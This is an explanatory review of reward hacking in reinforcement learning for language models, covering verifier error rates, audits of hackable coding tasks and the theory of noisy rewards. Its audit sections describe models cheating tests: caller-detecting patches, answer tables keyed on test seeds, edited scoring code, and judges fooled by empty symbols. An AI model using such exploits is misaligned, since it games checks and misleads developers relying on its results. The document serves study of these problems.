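# How many exploitable environments reinforcement learning training can tolerate

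## What an exploitable environment is and what it means to tolerate one

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI's o1 model started the current wave of reinforcement learning for large language models, first in mathematics and programming and later in office work such as editing spreadsheets or updating customer records. Much of this training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can check the result, either by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running the model's code against tests.

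In reinforcement learning, a model is trained in environments. Each environment consists of a task or a family of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the grader that scores the outcome. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, give some examples. One is a code repository with a bug in it, where the grader runs the project's tests after the model has attempted a repair. Another is a working copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates and the grader checks its answer. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

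Graders have gaps that a model can learn to exploit during training. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against this as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Yet much research finds that training can still work when a large share of grades are wrong. Other research finds that a model that learns to cheat on a few tasks may also cheat, or do worse things, elsewhere. Any estimate of how many exploitable environments a training run can tolerate has to account for both findings.

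### One training step

Suppose the task is to repair a function that should sort a list of dates. The model makes several separate attempts. Each attempt, from reading the instructions to handing in the code, is a rollout. A verifier then grades every rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and this score is the training reward. The verifier may be a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones), an answer checker for mathematics, or a judge model, which is another language model instructed to grade.

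The software next has to turn scores into a change in the model. Researchers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close relative of it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, typically needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well an attempt ought to score. GRPO saves that expense by comparing rollouts of the same task with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

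*advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. When the verifier grades only the end result, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout has the same advantage, so training reinforces a line of code that tricked the tests as much as the twenty legitimate lines around it. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing a rollout's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

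Then the cycle repeats with other tasks. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or roughly 5.3 million rollouts in total (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

Suppose the model makes eight rollouts of the date-sorting task and two are correct. Correct grading gives two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, which takes the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If one of the six wrong programs passes because of a gap in the tests, three rollouts earn a 1, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.484.

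| Rollouts | Reward, correct grading | Advantage | Reward, one wrong program accepted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.29 |
| One wrong program that fits the gap | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong programs | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

The correct programs are still reinforced, but a quarter less strongly. The wrong program that fits the gap would have been mildly discouraged, but it is instead reinforced as strongly as each correct one, so a third of the reinforcement in this group goes to a bad answer. One such accident among millions of rollouts hardly matters, but it begins to matter if the same wrong program appears in the next group and is rewarded again.

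A false pass gets the largest advantage on tasks that the model cannot yet do. If all eight programs are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the verifier wrongly passes one of the eight, that program's advantage is +2.65, about twice that of the false pass in the easier group, because no correct rollout also earns the reward. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they consider a task worth training on. That is a sensible filter against impossible tasks, but an impossible task with a loophole in its grader would get through it.

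### Grading errors, exploits and reward hacking

The true reward is the score that a correct verifier would have given. The formula above contains only the training reward. The developer has to decide what counts as correct, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. If the aim is sound reasoning, a verifier that checks only the answer makes a mistake when it passes a right answer that the model reached through faulty steps.

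A verifier makes a false negative when it rejects correct work, like a teacher who crosses out 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2. It makes a false positive when it rewards wrong work, like a teacher who misreads a 7 as a 1 and ticks a wrong answer. The false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that the verifier rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that it rewards. One minus the sum of the two rates gives J, a common measure of how much information the training reward carries.

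It also matters what an error depends on. A tired teacher who misgrades one sheet in twenty makes random errors, because nothing about the pupils' answers, except whether they are right, affects which sheets are misgraded. A teacher who never turns the sheet over, and gives credit for whatever may be on the back, makes a systematic error, which follows from a property of the work and will recur next week. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They note that the two error rates stay constant through training when errors are random but can change when errors are systematic, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the error. A false-positive rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at the end.

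*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every rollout that produces it. Most studies of robustness to noise instead simulate errors that occur at random, independently on each attempt, so their reassuring results may not apply to the gaps in an actual test suite.

An exploit is a behaviour that reliably earns training reward without earning true reward. A model that uses an exploit instead of solving the task is reward hacking. An environment is exploitable if the model can reach at least one exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can find an exploit from repeated scores alone, without seeing the verifier's code. The model must still happen on the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.

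Models differ in which exploits they can find. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference repair. Given the same tests and instructions, a stronger model found about two and a half times as many hackable tasks as a weaker one. Whether an environment is exploitable therefore depends partly on the model, and a collection that was safe enough for last year's model may not be safe enough for its successor.

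Some exploits are blatant. One of the repairs in Rajan's audit checks which function called it and behaves differently inside two of the test functions. Another repair, from a public set of training data, recognises the random seeds that the tests use and returns answers from a prepared table. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, describes models that modified the scoring code or got hold of the stored answer. But Rajan also found a rewarded repair that loads only 400 of a library's 589 lexers (components that split source code into meaningful pieces), which may simply be unfinished work that the tests failed to catch. The GRPO formula treats this repair exactly like the table of prepared answers, though a model may pick up quite different habits from the two.

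Watching the training reward does not reveal any of this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the mathematical conditions under which that reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that the observations available during training are not, in general, enough to detect the wrongly accepted answers. Someone has to check correctness by other means, at least on a sample.

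### Two meanings of "tolerate"

A training run can tolerate exploitable environments in two senses. The first is that the model still learns the intended skill about as well as it would have with correct graders, which can be checked by measuring true reward on fresh tasks. The second is that the model acquires no bad disposition. A disposition is a tendency that appears across many situations, including ones absent from training, so checking for one means observing the model in settings that may look nothing like the flawed environment.

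A run can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums with decimals and had the verifier accept any output that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and put an arbitrary number in the answer box, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The run failed to teach arithmetic, but a habit of adding useless code to sums gives little reason to expect sabotage or deceit in other work.

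For the opposite case, imagine 10,000 coding tasks, of which 100 have an exploit that the model learns to use. The other 9,900 still teach it to program, and its scores on new, well-graded tasks may be indistinguishable from those of a model trained without exploits. But it has also practised tampering with tests thousands of times. Whether that practice carries over to other situations is a separate empirical question. In some experiments, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour has led to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. The models that METR caught cheating in 2025 were among the most capable of their day, so a model can evidently be both skilled and ready to cheat, although METR's examples do not establish that flawed training environments were the cause. A study that measures only accuracy therefore cannot show whether training has made a model more likely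 to cheat.

### Four things to count

A figure of five per cent exploitable could mean the share of environments that can be exploited, the share of tasks inside them that can be, the share of training rollouts spent on flawed tasks, or the share of rollouts that actually use an exploit. These shares can differ widely. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds one, so a single fault in the spreadsheet's grading could affect more tasks than faults in a hundred coding environments.

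Suppose a training set has 1,000 environments with ten tasks each, and 100 of the environments have a flaw that affects three tasks in each. Then 10% of environments and 3% of tasks are flawed. With 16 rollouts per task, 4,800 of the 160,000 rollouts go to flawed tasks. This is also 3%, though that share would change if the developer retired tasks once the model passed them often enough. Early in training, perhaps one in a hundred of those 4,800 rollouts finds the exploit, which is 48 rollouts, or 0.03% of the total. In a later pass through the same tasks, with the environments unchanged, nine in ten may use it, which is 4,320 rollouts, or 2.7% of the total.

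Published figures also use different units. Rajan's audit reports rates of 22.4% for hackable tasks in one collection, with the weaker attacker, and 6.9% for wrong but rewarded attempts in another. These rates are not interchangeable. An audit before training can count flawed environments and tasks, but the GRPO update works on rollouts, so training reinforces an exploit only through the rollouts that use it.

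For a developer, this is a budget decision. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, whose company sells environments, describe a choice between many cheaply generated tasks and fewer carefully engineered ones in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). With a fixed budget, more tasks leave less money to find and close the gaps in each task's grader.

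## How common exploitable environments are

Outside auditors can examine only published environments, so the available figures may not hold for the private ones that large laboratories buy. In the most detailed audit, which covered coding environments, Rajan found that 3% to 58% of tasks were hackable, depending on the collection and the model that attacked it. A much smaller share of the submitted programs that passed the tests, about 1% to 7%, were wrong.

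### Attacking the tests

A patch (a set of changes to a program) that passes the tests in an odd way may still be correct, so an auditor needs a way to show that it is wrong. Rajan judged patches against the reference patch, which is the fix made by the project's own programmers. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the attacking model received the bug report, the tests a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch with an instruction not to copy it. Rajan ran 127 patches by Claude Sonnet 4, and 25 of them, across 14 tasks, passed the tests.

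Rajan then removed every patch whose changed lines matched the reference patch's. For each remaining patch, another model wrote a short program that ran the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan counted the task as hackable if any result differed from the reference patch's. The attacker had fixed the bug on three of the 14 tasks, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives 28.5%, but that figure comes from an earlier version of Rajan's paper, and the current version replaces it.

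A patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, because a bug report often allows several fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rate to 8.2%. Counting only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks gives 16.3%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stronger attacker in Rajan's audit, broke 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. Across all three runs, it broke 35 different tasks. A test suite checks a limited number of inputs, so a great many wrong programs could pass it, and an attack finds only those that one model manages to write in a few tries. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, Sonnet's rate dropped to 32.0%, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real repair.

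A model in training has no reference patch, so the 32.0% figure is closer to its situation. Nobody asks it to cheat, and it may not see the tests, which makes exploits harder to find, but it gets a very large number of attempts. The sample is also small, with 49 tasks from two of the collection's twelve projects.

### What the tests let through

To find out how often ordinary attempts pass tests they should fail, Rajan turned to data that developers had already used to train models. SWE-smith is a public set of coding tasks, and its developers released 5,016 rollouts that they had used to train an open coding model by imitation. They had kept each rollout because its patch passed the tests, so the tests selected the training data much as a verifier does in reinforcement learning.

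Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference, leaving out any that matched it. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. A model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. The estimated share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person checked these verdicts.

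The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another public training set. One of the wrong fixes there sets a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the user has chosen the option that should prevent it. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3%. Two of the nine wrong fixes in that sample came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could earn full reward without fixing the reported bug.

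| Collection | What Rajan counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4 attacking | Hackable tasks | 22.4% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 attacking | Hackable tasks | 57.8% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5.5 without the reference | Hackable tasks | 32.0% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Hackable tasks | 23% of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Hackable tasks | 8.0% of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Hackable tasks | 3.2% of 62 |
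| SWE-smith | Wrong patches among those rewarded | 6.9% of 873 |
| R2E-Gym | Wrong patches among those rewarded | 5.4% of 485 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | Wrong patches among those rewarded | 2.3% of 384 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, five leading models | Wrong patches among those that passed | 0.9% of 1,344 |

An attacker could exploit 8% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of the passing patches from five leading models as wrong. Models that pass an exploitable task may well have solved it without using the loophole.

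The share of wrong patches also depends heavily on the standard of proof. Rajan cites TestJack, which writes extra tests for each passing attempt and rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound because it counts a patch as wrong only if the patch gave a different result on a stated requirement and three model reviews all found it wrong. TestJack also covered different models and attempts, so the gap does not come from the standard of proof alone.

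An agent can miss flaws in a grader even when it is told to attack it. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each of 61 scientific tasks, with instructions to study the grader and try several kinds of attack, and the agent earned no reward on any task. Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 such tasks, corrupted them in known ways and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations required by the task were missing. The agent had attempted four of those five tasks without finding the flaw, so those four were flawed but not exploitable by that agent in a single attempt.

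Existing test results offer weak evidence that loopholes help ordinary models. Across 134 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap exists because an attacker can hack only a task that it can pass at all. After Rajan allowed for this and pooled three attacks, a modest difference remained.

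### Repairing the tests

An obvious remedy is to have a language model write a new test for each exploit. The test has to fail on the exploit, and it has to pass on the reference patch so that it doesn't reject correct work. Rajan tried this on eight hackable tasks and used a judge model to decide whether each new test blocked its exploit.

The judge reported seven of the eight tasks repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. In a second attempt, Rajan added a gate that discarded any test that failed on the reference patch. It discarded 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Running the tests then confirmed two repairs out of eight. This attempt was not a fair trial of the gate, because a file mix-up had aimed most of its tests at the wrong versions of the exploits. The model calls cost $5.57 for the first attempt and $3.60 for the second. Gupta and Joshi quote nine repairs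 out of eleven for $3.60, but that count comes from the earlier version and relied on the judge's opinion.

Rajan later got better results by checking that the reference patch passes each new test and the wrong fix fails it. The pipeline produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. The model calls for comparing patches with their references cost $45.88 for SWE-smith, or about five cents per patch.

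Each such test blocks one known wrong patch but may let others pass. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks before releasing version 2, and Rajan's attacks still broke 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

### Which way different verifiers err

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on one difficult dataset.

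Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 answers that one checker had marked wrong and counted an answer as correct if two language models both accepted it. By that standard, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate, which would also depend on how many correct answers the checker accepted. They also found that during training, about 20% of all rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected.

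Many of these errors have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one of them, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93.0% of the failures. These percentages are not error rates for a training run, because models produce some of these variants more often than others. They do show that two developers using the same tasks with different checkers may be giving quite different rewards.

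Xin also found a checker whose false positives depend on the size of the answer. It tolerates a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was at least 10,000 (for example, 10,001 instead of 10,000) and none when it was smaller. The average false positive rate over Xin's sample was 16.0%, which would mislead anyone training on only large or only small numbers.

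Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because they check only a few inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an eighty-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. They also cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where the original tests of a similar set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives were wrong programs, so the longer suite had also rejected some correct ones.

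Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. A task can have both faults if its tests require one detail of the reference patch but don't check the behaviour requested in the bug report.

Judge models tend to err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi report that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. J is therefore about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the checker.

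Particular inputs can fool a judge far more often than its average error rate suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of judges. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters accepted 29.7% of answers that consisted of an empty symbol, such as an opening brace. Larger size helped only partly. On the six kinds of fake answer reported in detail, a general model with 72 billion parameters was fooled at most 1.3% of the time, but a mathematics model of the same size accepted 37.8% of one kind. Two small models trained to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were the most robust, accepting at most 1.1%.

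These tendencies have exceptions. Gupta and Joshi mention a learned reward model that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate verifier program for each theorem. One of the researchers judged 177 of the trained models' outputs by hand and found no errors caused by a faulty verifier. However, the verifiers had accepted 101 of those outputs, and a sample of that size could easily miss a fault that affects one acceptance in a hundred.

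### Planting exploits on purpose

An auditor who searches for unknown flaws never knows how many are left, and often has to argue about whether a rollout involved cheating. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid both problems by planting the exploits themselves. They gave the model a simulated file system alongside text games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. A file may contain the solution, or the game's source code may reveal a bug, such as one that allows a large disk on top of a smaller one. In two-player games, the model can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Software records each use of a planted exploit, so nobody has to interpret the rollout.

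Twelve models played 21 games in series of three, and a series counted as hacked if the model used an exploit in any of its games. Models used the bugs in 34.8% of series, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the hidden solution in 12.7% and inserted text in 3.8%, for an average hack rate of 17.2%. Average rates for single models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one exploit did not reliably predict its rate on another. GLM-5.1, for example, read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but opened the hidden solution in only 10%.

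In further experiments with five of the models, hack rates mostly rose as the games got harder. An explicit ban on hacking lowered the rates, but not to zero. Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. A model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

The standard instructions did not forbid opening other files, so some of these hacks may have come from curiosity. Every game contained an exploit, so the figures estimate how often a model uses an available exploit, not how many real environments contain one. They also come from models that had finished training, and a model still in training might use an exploit far more often.

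### Why a rate can change during training

The effect of a systematic error on a judge's false-positive rate during training depends on how often the model triggers it. One of Huang and colleagues' judges accepted 23.6% of answers consisting of an empty symbol. If one wrong answer in 10,000 had this form before training, the weakness would add about 0.002 percentage points to the judge's false-positive rate, and an audit of a few thousand ordinary answers would probably miss it. If training then taught the model to give such an answer half the times it was wrong, the same weakness would add almost 12 percentage points, even though the judge had not changed.

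A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a weak guide to how well it will resist hacking during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge and improved its accuracy, but a model in training learned to fool the improved version after about 450 iterations. The original judge showed no sign of being hacked during training, even though fake answers fooled it easily in direct tests. They suspect that the model they were training was too weak to exploit the original judge, in which case a stronger model might succeed.

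False negative rates can also shift. The answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected more correct answers from stronger models, whose solutions to harder problems took forms that the rules did not cover. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger shift for a verifier that works without an answer key, which correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. That comparison used different finished models, and they caution that nobody has directly measured how much static audits understate exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

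## Random grading errors and why training averages them out

Suppose a verifier makes random errors, passing 20% of wrong rollouts and rejecting 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. Training strongly reinforces a wrong program when it happens to pass, but the same program fails four times out of five, so over many rollouts training still discourages it. Random errors weaken the learning signal without reversing it, unless they are so frequent that the verifier does no better than chance. Experiments mostly support this, but the loss in final accuracy varies between them, from almost nothing to 30 percentage points.

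### Why only J survives

In the example, a correct rollout earns an average training reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2. One formula covers both cases, and Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, both build on it:

*average training reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward*

GRPO then subtracts the group mean. If the model solves the task a quarter of the time, the mean of a large group is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.375. Correct rollouts sit 0.525 above it on average, and wrong ones 0.175 below. With correct grading the distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors have multiplied both by exactly 0.7. The false-positive rate has dropped out because it adds the same amount to every rollout's average reward:

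*average reward − group mean = J × (true reward − share of correct rollouts)*

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.433 to 0.484, so the average advantage of a correct rollout falls from 1.73 to 1.08, or 63% of its clean value. El Mansouri and colleagues derive that, in general, the errors multiply the learning signal by J and by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one.

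That ratio depends on how hard the task is. The table shows the learning signal as a share of its strength under correct grading for three verifiers, each with a J of 0.7. The values are calculated from the rule, assuming large groups.

| Share of rollouts that are correct | 30% false positives only | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 30% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 36% | 83% |
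| 50% | 73% | 70% | 73% |
| 95% | 83% | 45% | 32% |

On a task that the model rarely solves, correct grading gives nearly every rollout a 0, so the rare success stands out. False passes make that success harder to distinguish because they give failed rollouts a 1 too. On a task that the model nearly always solves, the rare failure is the informative result, and false rejections obscure it by giving successful rollouts a 0.

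Averaging out the errors also takes a lot of rollouts. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps individual advantages at about the same typical size, so the signal falls to 63% of its strength while the random scatter stays about the same. Estimating the right direction equally well would take about 2.5 times as many rollouts (1 ÷ 0.63²).

### From one update to a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this reasoning to the whole course of training. They follow p, the share of rollouts on a task that are wrong. In the simplest version, where the model has one right and one wrong way to do the task, p changes as follows:

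*rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²*

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the training reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides which way the model moves:

- If J is above zero, wrong rollouts become rarer and p heads towards 0.
- If J is zero, the verifier passes right and wrong rollouts equally often, and p only drifts by chance.
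- If J is below zero, the verifier passes wrong rollouts more often than correct ones, and p heads towards 1.

Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which types spread if they do better than average. The squared terms make progress slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If the model never succeeds, p stays at 1 however good the verifier is.

The paper's title refers to its main prediction, that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. The judge that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 has about that J, so if its errors were random, a developer could in principle compensate for them with twice the computation.

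But the prediction assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting away from the earlier copy of the model. With such a penalty, the reward pulls the model towards correct answers while the penalty pulls it back towards the earlier copy, so a weaker reward signal moves the model less far. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is then strictly lower than with correct grading, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues get the same result from their own equations when they add the penalty.

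To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each rollout with unit tests, then flipped the grade at random with chosen probabilities. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no drift penalty, and they repeated each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 separate problems that the models solved on the first attempt.

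| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training with the verifier that had 20% false positives and 10% false negatives gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 for correct grading. The boundary also appears at J = 0, as the theory predicts. The collapse just below zero is surprisingly steep. Rad and colleagues suggest this is because the training software gave zero to answers that ran past the length limit, which may have added false negatives and pushed J further down. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy grading would eventually have caught up with the one graded correctly.

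### How much accuracy the errors cost

The most reassuring results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, with three unit tests per problem and 16 rollouts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random whether to invert every test result for every rollout in its group. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, and this factor is again J.

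The clean runs ended with an average score of 0.890 on 90 separate problems, up from 0.487 before training. The table gives the difference between each setting's score near the end of training and 0.890, averaged over four to six runs per setting.

| Groups inverted | J | Difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
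| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stays within one point at error rates up to 20%, but the intervals include losses of almost three points. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and a new set of problems would add more variation. At a 50% error rate, where J is zero, the average score fell to 0.355 and scores varied very widely between runs.

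At 40%, the model mainly became less reliable. Its best rate of solving a problem at the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but it still solved as many problems within 16 attempts as the clean model did. In all these runs, some of what the model learned may have been how to present its answers. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer, and Plesner and colleagues never corrupted the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the model could learn to hand in a complete program even from a very noisy reward.

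Inverting whole groups also harms training less than flipping individual rollouts or test results. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.864, compared with 0.891 with 10% of groups inverted and 0.900 with clean grading. Flipping individual test results lowered the peak to 0.854. GLM4 9B, from another model family, showed the same pattern in single runs. J is 0.8 for all three kinds of error, so J alone does not determine how much performance drops.

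One reason is that individual flips create differences between rollouts that deserve the same grade. When all 16 rollouts are correct, inverting the group gives every rollout a 0, so training makes no change. Flipping only one grade gives that correct program an advantage of nearly −4. All-correct groups become common as the model improves. A judge grades each rollout separately, so individual flips are probably the better model of its occasional random errors. A wrong answer key affects the whole group, but that error repeats every time, so it is not random.

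Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the grade of every answer to some of the questions. With 40% of questions affected, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under correct grading. At 50% it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning. Qwen's very low starting score also suggests that it had a lot to learn about presenting its answers, which a noisy reward may teach more easily than mathematics.

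El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped individual grades while training five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on GSM8K (school-level word problems) or the harder MATH set. Scores were 0.2 to 30.7 points lower than with correct grading. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives (J = 0.3), Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%. The largest loss was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, which fell from 65.7% to 35.0% when J was 0.1.

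Differences in the training recipe probably explain part of the gap between these results and those of Plesner and colleagues. El Mansouri and colleagues used a drift penalty, which lowers the end point under noise, and left out GRPO's clipping rule. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points. A developer therefore cannot determine a tolerable error rate from J alone, because the same verifier may barely reduce one model's accuracy but halve another's.

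### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, a verifier with 70% false positives led to a score of 14.6%, and one with 70% false negatives led to 16.0%, with J at 0.3 in both cases. They conclude that false positives are more damaging and connect this to their formulas for late training. But those formulas imply the opposite, because they predict that the last mistakes disappear faster when the verifier makes no false negatives, as the 95% row of the first table shows.

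The early part of training explains the result better. The untrained model solved only 12.8% of the problems, and false positives do the most harm on tasks that a model usually fails. At a success rate of 13%, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. With groups of eight rollouts, that advantage shrinks to about a quarter, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct work often gives all eight a 0, and the model then learns nothing from the group. The direction of the finding therefore makes sense, but it should not hold for every task, because the same equation predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives on tasks that a model already solves most of the time.

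Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, in 25 combinations, but they explain why their results cannot settle the question. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every pass into a fail, and a second decided whether to turn every fail into a pass. If either change happens alone, all rollouts get the same reward and the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages reverse. Swapping the two rates therefore doesn't change the learning signal, except for a negligible effect from the formatting penalty. Scores still differed by up to 2.6 points between swapped settings. Each setting had essentially one run, so this difference shows roughly how much single runs can vary by chance.

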